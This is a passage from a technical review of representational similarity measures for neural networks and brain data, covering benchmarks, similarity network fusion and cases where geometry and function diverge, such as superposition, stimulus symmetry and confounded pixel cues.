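A classifier trained on limited data relies mostly on large components, while regression can also predict from very small ones. This may explain why regression scores low even though the behaviour comes from a linear readout, which could in principle undo any invertible linear transformation. Bo and colleagues note that trained networks can predict the activations of untrained networks well, although the two behave very differently.

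The difference between trained and untrained networks probably explains much of the table. At least four of the 19 models had random weights, so at least 60 of the 171 pairs compare a trained model with an untrained one. Every behavioural measure separates the two groups clearly, with a d′ of at least 1.68. Procrustes does too (3.73), but CCA (0.57) and regression (0.55) barely do. A measure could therefore have a high correlation just because it separates trained from untrained networks. Bo and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only coarse distinctions. Repeating the correlation with only trained models would show whether the ranking holds for the comparisons researchers usually make.

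Layer width may also have affected CKA's result. The study used ordinary, uncalibrated CKA on layers of 768 to 4,096 units, and some image sets contain only 160 images, which makes CKA's chance level high.

Soft matching was instead the best of the eight measures at separating convolutional networks from transformers, with a d′ of 1.61. It still separated them on the new tasks after Bo and colleagues reduced every layer to 768 randomly chosen units. Behaviour hardly distinguishes these architectures (the best behavioural measure reached only 0.61), so judging the measures by behaviour penalises soft matching for detecting a difference that does exist in the units. Bo and colleagues point out that unit-level structure would matter more if the readout were sparse and relied on a few units.

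### Fusing several measures

If measures detect different things, combining them might show more than any one alone. In its February 2026 version, *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* combined seven measures on the same 35 vision models with Similarity Network Fusion, a method from genomics. The method builds graphs, but this time the nodes are whole networks:

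1. Each measure's similarities become the edge weights of a graph of the 35 networks.
2. A sparse copy of each graph keeps only the edges from each network to its five nearest neighbours.
3. Each measure's full graph takes in information from the other measures, filtered through its own sparse graph.
4. After several rounds of step 3, the method averages the graphs.

With $m$ measures, the update in step 3 is, apart from small corrections for symmetry and numerical stability,

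$$P^{(v)}\leftarrow S^{(v)}\Bigl(\frac{1}{m-1}\sum_{u\ne v}P^{(u)}\Bigr)S^{(v)\top},$$

where $P^{(v)}$ is the full graph for measure $v$ and $S^{(v)}$ is the sparse one, with the weights in each row summing to 1. The new similarity of two networks is thus a weighted average of the similarities that the other measures find between the neighbours of the first and the neighbours of the second. An edge that only one measure supports tends to fade, while an edge that connects two groups of neighbours under several measures survives.

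The fused graph separated the model families with a d′ of 12.42, compared with 3.95 for RSA, 3.91 for CKA and 3.59 for soft matching. Procrustes reached 2.96, regression 2.09, and two forms of CCA 1.55 and 1.02.

The method probably produces a large part of this jump by smoothing the similarities. Suppose each network's neighbours are exactly the members of its own family, itself included, with equal weights. One update then replaces every similarity with the average for that pair of families. The variance within and between families drops to zero, and d′ becomes infinite however small the difference between the averages. This smoothing can remove noise, but it would raise d′ even with a single measure. The study's baseline, a plain average of all the measures, does no smoothing. Applying the same updates to RSA alone would show how much of the gain comes from combining measures.

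The clusters in the fused graph are more informative than its d′. Supervised convolutional networks and supervised transformers formed separate clusters, as expected. But self-supervised ResNets were closer to self-supervised transformers than to supervised networks of their own architecture, which suggests the training objective can matter more than the architecture. RSA alone showed only a coarse, diffuse split between convolutional networks and transformers, and the clusters from CCA were unstable.

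The paper also states that all the self-supervised models form one cluster, but it finds that masked autoencoders cluster with ConvNeXt and Swin, so the statement can hold only for the contrastive and related models. When CIFAR-10 images replaced ImageNet images, the supervised clusters stayed the same but the self-supervised ones changed. The finding about self-supervised models is therefore less certain and depends on the choice of stimuli.

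The study applied the same method to fMRI responses from the Natural Scenes Dataset. A good measure should give high similarity scores to the same visual region in different people and low scores to different regions. Fusion reached a d′ of 21.45, nearly five times that of the best single measure. The study had to leave out the two forms of CCA because their scores were inflated when a region had many more voxels than there were images, a failure that Kornblith and colleagues had explained for measures of this kind.

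A second test used the known order of the ventral stream, which runs from V1 through V2, V3 and V4 to higher visual areas. The study assigned these regions levels 1 to 5 and correlated the difference in level with the dissimilarity of the responses. Fusion matched the order best, and a plot of the fused similarities showed a smooth progression from V1 to V4, with V4 between the early areas and the higher ones. RSA and CKA, the best single measures here, already recovered the broad order, so fusion mainly sharpened it.

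Fusion also has drawbacks. A fused similarity does not show whether geometry, tuning or linearly readable information is responsible for it, so the study recommends returning to the individual measures to find out. The similarity of two networks also depends on which other networks are in the collection, because their neighbours contribute to it. Adding a new family could therefore change the scores of existing pairs.

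### What each yardstick rewards

The rankings from these studies conflict, even among measures that all depend on the geometry of the stimuli:

| Measure | Separation of families (d′) | Correlation with behaviour | Position in ReSi, vision |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSA | 3.95 | 0.53 | 13 |
| Linear CKA | 3.91 | 0.66 | 8 |
| Procrustes | 2.96 | 0.70 | 6 |
| Linear regression | 2.09 | 0.30 | 10 |

Of RSA, CKA and Procrustes, RSA is best at separating families of networks, followed by CKA and then Procrustes. The order is reversed for agreement with behaviour and in ReSi's vision tests, although ReSi uses different networks and mostly tests finer distinctions. Regression does poorly at separating families and on agreement with behaviour, but it ranks above RSA in ReSi's vision tests.

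A measure can separate network families by detecting any consistent trace of how a network was built, whether or not the trace affects what the network does. To agree with behaviour, it must be insensitive to differences that don't affect behaviour on the chosen tasks. Almudévar and Ortega explain that the two criteria cannot fully agree because similar representations are sufficient but not necessary for similar function. A measure can therefore lose points on a behavioural test for correctly detecting an internal difference between two networks that behave alike.

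Almudévar and Ortega show that the more fine-grained the task, the more similar two networks' representations must be for the networks to function similarly. In the limit, where the task is to reconstruct the input, similar function requires similar representations. Most of the image sets in the behavioural study have only 16 categories, so representations can differ in many ways without affecting behaviour. A task with hundreds of fine categories might favour measures that are sensitive to smaller differences.

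Neither family separation nor agreement with behaviour should be maximised, because a rule can score perfectly on either without using the networks' activations. Scoring pairs from the same family 1 and all other pairs 0 would separate the families perfectly, and comparing the networks' outputs directly would agree perfectly with behaviour. Ding and colleagues considered defining similarity by performance on a few tasks but rejected the idea, because a few tasks can miss differences that matter elsewhere. For example, their 100 fine-tuned BERT models would have looked nearly identical on ordinary sentences.

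## When geometry and function come apart

Benchmarks show how often a similarity measure agrees with an outside criterion, but seldom why it disagrees. To find out, researchers build pairs of systems whose relationship they know exactly and look for similarity scores that are too low or too high. Most of these are tests of RSA, and in some, matching or graph methods give a different result.

### Features packed into too few units

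Under superposition, a network stores more features than it has units by giving each feature its own direction. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* (Liu, Issa and colleagues, 2026) analyzes how similarity scores change when two networks hold the same features but pack them differently.

Suppose exactly one of four features, a, b, c and d, is present at a time. A network can represent them with two units by placing them at the corners of a square, with a opposite c and b opposite d. A second network does the same but places a opposite b and c opposite d. A readout from either network can identify the feature without error, but the RSA correlation between the two networks is −0.5 and their CKA is 0.5.

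In general, let $z$ hold the strengths of $n$ features in one stimulus. A network with $m$ units, where $m<n$, responds with $y=Az$, so the matrix $A$ packs the features into the units. The inner product between the responses to two stimuli is $z_i^{\top}Gz_j$, with $G=A^{\top}A$. Liu and colleagues proved that, with many stimuli and uncorrelated features of equal variance, RSA and linear CKA both approach

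$$\frac{\langle G_a,G_b\rangle}{\lVert G_a\rVert\,\lVert G_b\rVert},$$

where $\langle G_a,G_b\rangle$ is the sum of the products of matching entries. (Their version of RSA correlates inner products instead of distances.) The features $z$ no longer appear in this formula, so the score depends only on how the two networks pack them.

The diagonal of $G$ shows how strongly a network stores each feature, and the other entries show how much pairs of features interfere because their directions overlap. Two networks that store all features about equally strongly have similar diagonals, but if their feature directions are independent, their off-diagonal entries are unrelated. When the entries of $A$ are independent normal random numbers, the expected score is roughly the diagonal's share of the squared entries, $m/(m+n+1)$. With 1,000 features, this is 0.33 for 500 units, 0.09 for 100 units and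 0.01 for 10 units.

According to the theory of compressed sensing, a system can recover the features even when the score is low, provided that each stimulus has few active features. Recovering $k$ active features out of $n$ requires about $k\ln(n/k)$ units, up to a constant factor. For eight active features out of 1,000, that is about 39 units. Two networks with that many units and identical features would score only about 0.04.

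Linear regression scores fall in the same way, because one random set of $m$ directions captures only about $m/n$ of the variance along another. Rankings can also reverse, with the pair of networks that shares fewer features scoring higher. By the formula for random packing, two networks of 450 units that share 70% of their features score 0.22, while two that share all 1,000 features score 0.20 if one of them has only 150 units. Liu and colleagues found such reversals in their simulations.

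Unit matching has the same problem. *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* shows that a unit that mixes three features equally has a correlation of only 0.58 with a unit that responds to one of them. In the two packings of the square, the best pairing of units has a mean correlation of 0.5. Stimulus matching gives a Gromov-Wasserstein distance of 0 because both networks form a square, but none of the best-fitting pairings matches all four features correctly. With many features and random directions, the two shapes would also differ.

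Neighbour graphs might do better, since Liu and colleagues suggest that linear packing distorts long distances more than it disturbs neighbourhoods. That would fit the finding by Gröger and colleagues that models agree more on neighbours than on overall geometry. Liu and colleagues leave the formal analysis to future work, and the square is a counterexample. Each stimulus in the square keeps only one of its two neighbours, so mKNN is 0.5, below the chance level of 0.67.

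A more direct solution is to recover the features before comparing them. Liu and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on simulated networks with 1,024 features. When training used the true features, regression from one network's recovered features to the other network's activations scored close to 1, if there were enough units to recover the features. Autoencoders trained on activations alone closed much of the gap to that score.

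The evidence from real networks is weaker. For most pairs of layers from the image models DINO and CLIP, autoencoder features predicted the other network's activations better than raw activations did. But the researchers trained the autoencoders for each pair jointly and rewarded one network's features for reconstructing the other's activations. A nonlinear map trained for this purpose could predict better than a linear one even without superposition.

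If superposition is common, it could also explain why larger models look more alike. Their features may interfere less with each other, even if the models share no more features than smaller models do. This explanation assumes that networks pack their features in unrelated ways, which is the worst case for RSA. Cammarata also disputes superposition for many neurons.

### Symmetric stimuli

Two networks can also compute the same thing with different RDMs because the stimuli are symmetric. *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth, 2026) gives an example with four ReLU units that encode a direction on a circle. The units' preferred directions are 90 degrees apart. Each unit's activation is the cosine of the angle between its preferred direction and the stimulus, or zero if that cosine is negative.

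An offset $\varphi$ rotates all four preferred directions together. For any offset, the sum of the preferred directions, each weighted by its unit's activation, equals the stimulus. The offset therefore does not affect performance if all stimulus directions are equally common, the task treats them alike, and the readout rotates with the units.

The RDM does depend on the offset. If the four stimuli are the corners of the square, the inner product between the responses to opposite corners is always 0, while for neighbouring corners it is $\sin\varphi\cos\varphi$. At an offset of 0, each corner activates one unit and all six distances are equal. At 45 degrees, each corner activates two units and the inner product between neighbours is 0.5, so the responses to neighbouring corners are closer together than the responses to opposite corners.

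Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth proved that the similarity matrix stays the same only if rotating the stimuli has the effect of an orthogonal transformation on the activations. The two linear units of the original square satisfy this condition, but the four ReLU units do not. The table compares the ReLU network at offsets of 0 and 45 degrees, using eight evenly spaced stimuli:

| Measure | Score |
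|---|---|
| RSA (Spearman) | 0.72 |
| Linear CKA | 0.89 |
| Best one-to-one matching of units | 0.54 |
| mKNN, k = 2 | 1 |
| Gromov-Wasserstein distance | 0 |

The neighbour graph is the same at both offsets because each stimulus keeps the same two nearest neighbours on the circle. The Gromov-Wasserstein distance is 0 because one network responds to each stimulus as the other responds to the stimulus 45 degrees away. However, the matching rate is also 0, because every best-fitting pairing gives all eight stimuli the wrong partner. Stimulus matching removes the effect of the symmetry by ignoring the labels, so it would also miss a relabelling that changes the function. Unit matching is more sensitive to the offset than RSA is.

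The effect shrinks with more units. For wide tuning curves like these, changing the offset changes the normalised similarity between two stimuli by up to 0.5 with four units, but by only 0.10 with eight. Narrower tuning curves increase the variation again. Training can also reduce the effective number of units. In one experiment, stochastic gradient descent aligned 15 units into four directions, and the offset kept drifting as training continued, so the RDM changed with it. In another, a penalty on activity silenced all but four of 15 units.

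The same effect appeared in 1,000 autoencoders trained to reproduce 180 rotated versions of one handwritten Japanese character. CKA between two networks fell as the difference between their offsets grew (r = −0.91), but offset had no clear relation to reconstruction error.

Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth computed a similarity matrix over rotated copies of an image for each of three pretrained image models, ResNet-18, ConvNeXt-Tiny and DINOv2. They shifted each matrix's rows and columns to start from another angle, and CKA between the original and shifted matrices varied with the shift. The Gromov-Wasserstein distance would be 0 by construction, since a shift only relabels the stimuli. The result shows that CKA can depend on the starting angle in ordinary models. It does not show that the shifted representations serve the same function, since object recognition probably does not treat all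 orientations alike. The researchers present the result only as an existence proof.

### Linear networks with the same output

In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) asked how much a task constrains the hidden layer. They studied networks that compute $\hat y=W_2W_1x$, where $W_1$ maps the input to the hidden layer and $W_2$ maps the hidden layer to the output.

Suppose such a network has to reproduce the coordinates of the square, so that $W_2W_1$ is the identity matrix. The first layer can triple the activations of hidden unit 1 if the second layer divides them by three. The output is still perfect, although RSA between the distorted and undistorted versions is 0. However, the distorted version needs larger weights, with squares that sum to 11.1 instead of 4. The minimum sum is 4, and only rotations and reflections of the square reach it, so requiring the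 smallest weights fixes the RDM.

Braun and colleagues derived the general result for four kinds of perfect solution:

| Solution | What it keeps as small as possible | RDM of the hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| General | Nothing | Almost free |
| Least squares | The overall map $W_2W_1$ | Almost free |
| Minimum representation norm | Hidden activations and $W_2$ | Fixed by the training data |
| Minimum weight norm | $W_1$ and $W_2$ | Fixed by the training data |

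The two minimum-norm solutions generally have different RDMs, so their RSA score can be below 1 even when they compute the same function. They coincide if the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance. To show how little the function constrains the representations in other solutions, Braun and colleagues arranged a network's hidden representations in the shape of an elephant without changing its output.

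They then asked what might push a network towards a fixed RDM. Good performance on new data does not, and neither does robustness to noisy inputs, because the effect of input noise on the output depends only on the product $W_2W_1$. The effect of noise in the weights also depends on how that product is split between the two layers. The hidden activations multiply any error in $W_2$, and $W_2$ multiplies any error in $W_1$, so larger values amplify the errors more. With suitably scaled noise, the minimum-representation-norm solutions are exactly the ones whose performance suffers least.

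When Braun and colleagues let networks move among equally good solutions, RSA scores fluctuated in comparisons that involved a least-squares solution, whether or not the two networks computed the same function. The performance of linear regression also depended more on the kind of solution than on the function. It was worst at predicting free solutions from minimum-norm ones, because free solutions can include input directions that the task does not need.

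Matching and graph methods are robust to only some of the changes in geometry that leave a network's function intact. Unit matching is unaffected when one unit's activations are tripled, and neighbour graphs tolerate moderate stretching. But a hidden layer's activations can be rearranged into the shape of an elephant without changing the network's function. This rearrangement need not preserve the original units, neighbours or distances, so no method that compares only activations could show that the function is unchanged.

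A nonlinear network's representations can also change without changing its predictions. Braun and colleagues trained a ReLU network on handwritten digits from MNIST, then reshaped its activations into a picture of two elephants without changing any of its predicted labels on the training set. Before this change, the network had a task-specific RDM, as expected after training from small initial weights. This gives some reason to trust RSA between networks trained from small initial weights, but that reason depends on how they were trained, since networks that compute the same function can have different RDMs.

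Braun and colleagues also point out that two networks can have the same hidden representation and different functions, where a network's function is what its own second layer computes. This is consistent with Almudévar and Ortega's proof that similar representations are sufficient for similar function, because their proof considers what an ideal readout could extract from each representation.

### High scores from confounded images

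A high RSA score can be misleading too. In *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022) trained one VGG-16 network on ordinary CIFAR-10 images. For other networks, they added a single pixel to every training image, and its position indicated the class. These networks classified images perfectly with the pixel and at about chance without it, so they relied on the pixel alone.

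In one condition, the distances between the ten pixel positions mirrored the distances between the ten classes in the ordinary network. For example, if the ordinary network arranged four classes as a square, the pixels for those classes would go at the corners of a square in the image. On test images with the pixel, the RSA score between the two networks was about as high as between two ordinary networks. The score was much lower when the pixel positions did not mirror the class distances, and on images without the pixel.

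The same method worked with recordings from the macaque inferior temporal (IT) cortex, a high-level visual area. A network that relied on a small patch in each image matched the IT recordings as closely as a network trained on ImageNet and then on the unaltered images. In both experiments, however, the researchers had to know the target RDM to place the pixel or patch.

In the final experiment, which did not need this information, Dujmović and colleagues placed the pixels according to the hierarchy of six categories, for example with animate categories near each other and faces near faces. The network's RSA score with human IT cortex was as high as that of a network trained on natural images, and significantly higher than with randomly placed pixels. Any feature, such as colour or texture, could therefore produce a high score if its differences followed the category hierarchy. The experiment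 makes such confounds plausible, but to show that one explains a published result, researchers would have to find the actual feature.

Matching and graph methods would probably not help separate the two networks. If every dog image contains the same telltale pixel, a unit that detects the pixel and a unit that detects dogs can have the same tuning curve, so unit matching would pair them. Neighbour graphs and stimulus matching start from the same distances as RSA. The only way to tell the networks apart is to change the stimuli, for example by removing the pixel. In a later workshop paper, *Inferring DNN-Brain Alignment Using Representational Similarity Analyses Can Be Problematic*, Dujmovic, Bowers and colleagues (2024) call for more RSA studies that manipulate images to test a theory.

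### How the units are organised

Two networks can classify the same stimuli and have similar RDMs even when their units are tuned differently. In *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026) trained small convolutional networks on MNIST with an extra objective that made the tuning curves of units preferring the same digit more similar. Accuracy stayed at about 98.5%, but the units formed clusters specialized for particular digits instead of the continuum found in an ordinary network.

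The table compares clustered networks with ordinary ones, and ordinary networks with one another, over 20 random starts:

| Measure | Ordinary networks | Clustered networks |
|---|---|---|
| RSA | 0.958 | 0.961 |
| CKA | 0.976 | 0.976 |
| Procrustes | 0.950 | 0.941 |
| Gromov-Wasserstein similarity of the units | 0.958 | 0.502 |

Only the last measure changed significantly. It applies the Gromov-Wasserstein distance in a new way, comparing distances between units instead of distances between stimuli. The method represents each network's units as points, placing similarly tuned units close together, and measures how well the two clouds of points match. It does not require a known correspondence between units, so it can compare networks of different widths.

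This distance does not replace unit matching, though. The two units of the square are as far apart as the two units of its rotated copy, so applying it directly to their tuning curves would give 0, even though the best pairing of units has a correlation of only 0.71. It reflects whether units form clusters or a continuum, but not whether individual units have counterparts.

RSA was somewhat sensitive to the clustering. As Bertram and colleagues strengthened the extra objective, the clustered network's RSA similarity to the ordinary network fell from 0.997 to 0.897. At the strength used in the main comparison, it was 0.968, a smaller drop than a different random start caused.

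The evidence that the clustered networks function differently is mixed. Their units had more specific effects on single digits, and units that preferred the same digit were more strongly connected. On heavily blurred images, the clustered networks averaged 28% accuracy, compared with 32% for ordinary networks, but the difference was not significant at any single level of blur. Bertram and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment does not isolate the effect of clustering, because the extra objective also sharpened the units' tuning.

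They also took subsets of neurons from mouse retina and visual cortex. Some subsets were spread over all types of tuning, while others came from a few groups of similarly tuned neurons. For both kinds of subset, RSA similarity to the full population was almost always close to its maximum. One exception among the other measures was nearest-neighbour classifier accuracy, which in one cortical dataset fell from 0.80 for the spread-out subset to 0.20 for the grouped one. A method based on neighbours can thus detect a loss that barely affects the correlation of all distances.

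### Choosing what to compare

All these measures compare representations over a fixed set of stimuli, and the choice of stimuli can change the result greatly. In the one-unit layer with nine stimuli in three groups, Spearman RSA is 0.22 when the second and third groups trade places. If a researcher leaves out the third group, the distances among the remaining six stimuli keep the same rank order, so RSA is 1.

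Measuring this effect on real data requires knowing the correct geometry in advance. In *A Better Metric Will Not Save You*, Khaous and Wisniewski (2026) used vowels, whose acoustic arrangement does not depend on any model. The two lowest resonances of the vocal tract, called formants, give each vowel a position on a plane, and the distances between these positions form a reference RDM. They compared it with 27 representations of speech from 15 languages, including pretrained speech and audio models, simple spectral features, untrained networks and a model trained only on images.

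The pretrained models had a median RSA of 0.90 with the reference, the spectral features 0.85 and the untrained networks 0.50. The main question was how far the gap between pretrained models and spectral features depends on the choice of vowels. To find out, the researchers drew 500 random subsets at each of several sizes from the 28 English vowel categories, and compared the pretrained model HuBERT-large with one set of spectral features:

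| Vowel categories | Average gap in RSA | Standard deviation across subsets |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.055 | 0.144 |
| 12 | 0.059 | 0.047 |
| 20 | 0.058 | 0.023 |
| 28 | 0.059 | (only one set) |

The gaps from two subsets of five vowels differed by 0.146 on average, more than twice the gap of 0.0545 that both were meant to estimate. Changing the number of categories moved the average gap by only 0.005. Khaous and Wisniewski conclude that the choice of categories matters and their number does not. But the result depends far less on which categories are chosen when there are more of them, so the number matters too. Part of this decline comes from overlap, since any two subsets of 20 out of 28 categories must share at least 12.

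The figure of 0.146 comes from one language, two representations and a very small set. With 14 categories, the ranking of all 27 representations was similar from one subset to another (rank correlation 0.93). With five categories, which give only ten pairwise distances to correlate, the rank correlation fell to 0.54, or to 0.31 without the untrained networks and the image model. Spanish, Mandarin and Polish have inventories of about five categories.

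Rankings of languages were less stable. Khaous and Wisniewski ranked the 15 languages by score under two distance measures, and the rankings had a correlation of 0.43, which was not clearly different from zero. Ranking the languages by the gap between two representations was similarly unreliable when they excluded vowels shorter than 100 milliseconds. In Polish, the only language in which spectral features were ahead, this exclusion reduced their lead from 0.047 to 0.002.

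When Khaous and Wisniewski merged the 28 English categories into 12, the six weakest representations gained 0.12 on average and the six strongest only 0.03. Reporting each model's best layer gave deep models a further advantage, which accounted for 46% of their margin over the spectral features.

CKA and Procrustes distance ranked the 27 representations much as RSA did. Khaous and Wisniewski argue that a measure's invariances cannot correct a choice made before the distance matrix is computed. Their argument applies equally to graph and matching methods, although they did not test these. Neighbour graphs may be even more sensitive to this choice, because a category's neighbours depend on which other categories are in the set. Unit matching does not avoid the problem either, because tuning curves consist of responses to the chosen stimuli.

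### Geometry without mechanism

One reply to these cases is that RSA was never meant to show that two systems work the same way. Bertram and colleagues grant this, and Dujmović and colleagues say they object to inferences from RSA rather than to RSA itself. Liu and colleagues likewise treat similarity of activations and similarity of features as separate questions. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth note that sensitivity to the offset can be useful for finding out how mixed a code is.

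This defence also has a philosophical version, which Dujmović and colleagues call holism. On this view, a representation gets its meaning from its relations to the other representations in the same system, not from the features of the world that cause it. Two systems with the same geometry therefore represent the stimuli in the same way by definition, even if one responds to dogs and the other to a pixel. Dujmović and colleagues reply that this discards what psychologists and neuroscientists often want to know, such as whether a visual system identifies objects by their shape or by how their surfaces reflect light.

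The defence works well for the ring of ReLU units, the linear networks and the clustered units. RSA describes the geometry correctly in each case, and the mistake would be to draw conclusions from it about function or individual units. The defence works less well for the pixel networks and the vowels, where the geometry itself changes with the stimuli. The pixel network resembles an ordinary network on one set of images but not on another, so neither score describes the geometry of the network as a whole. Researchers therefore need to state which stimuli a claim covers, even when the claim is only about geometry.
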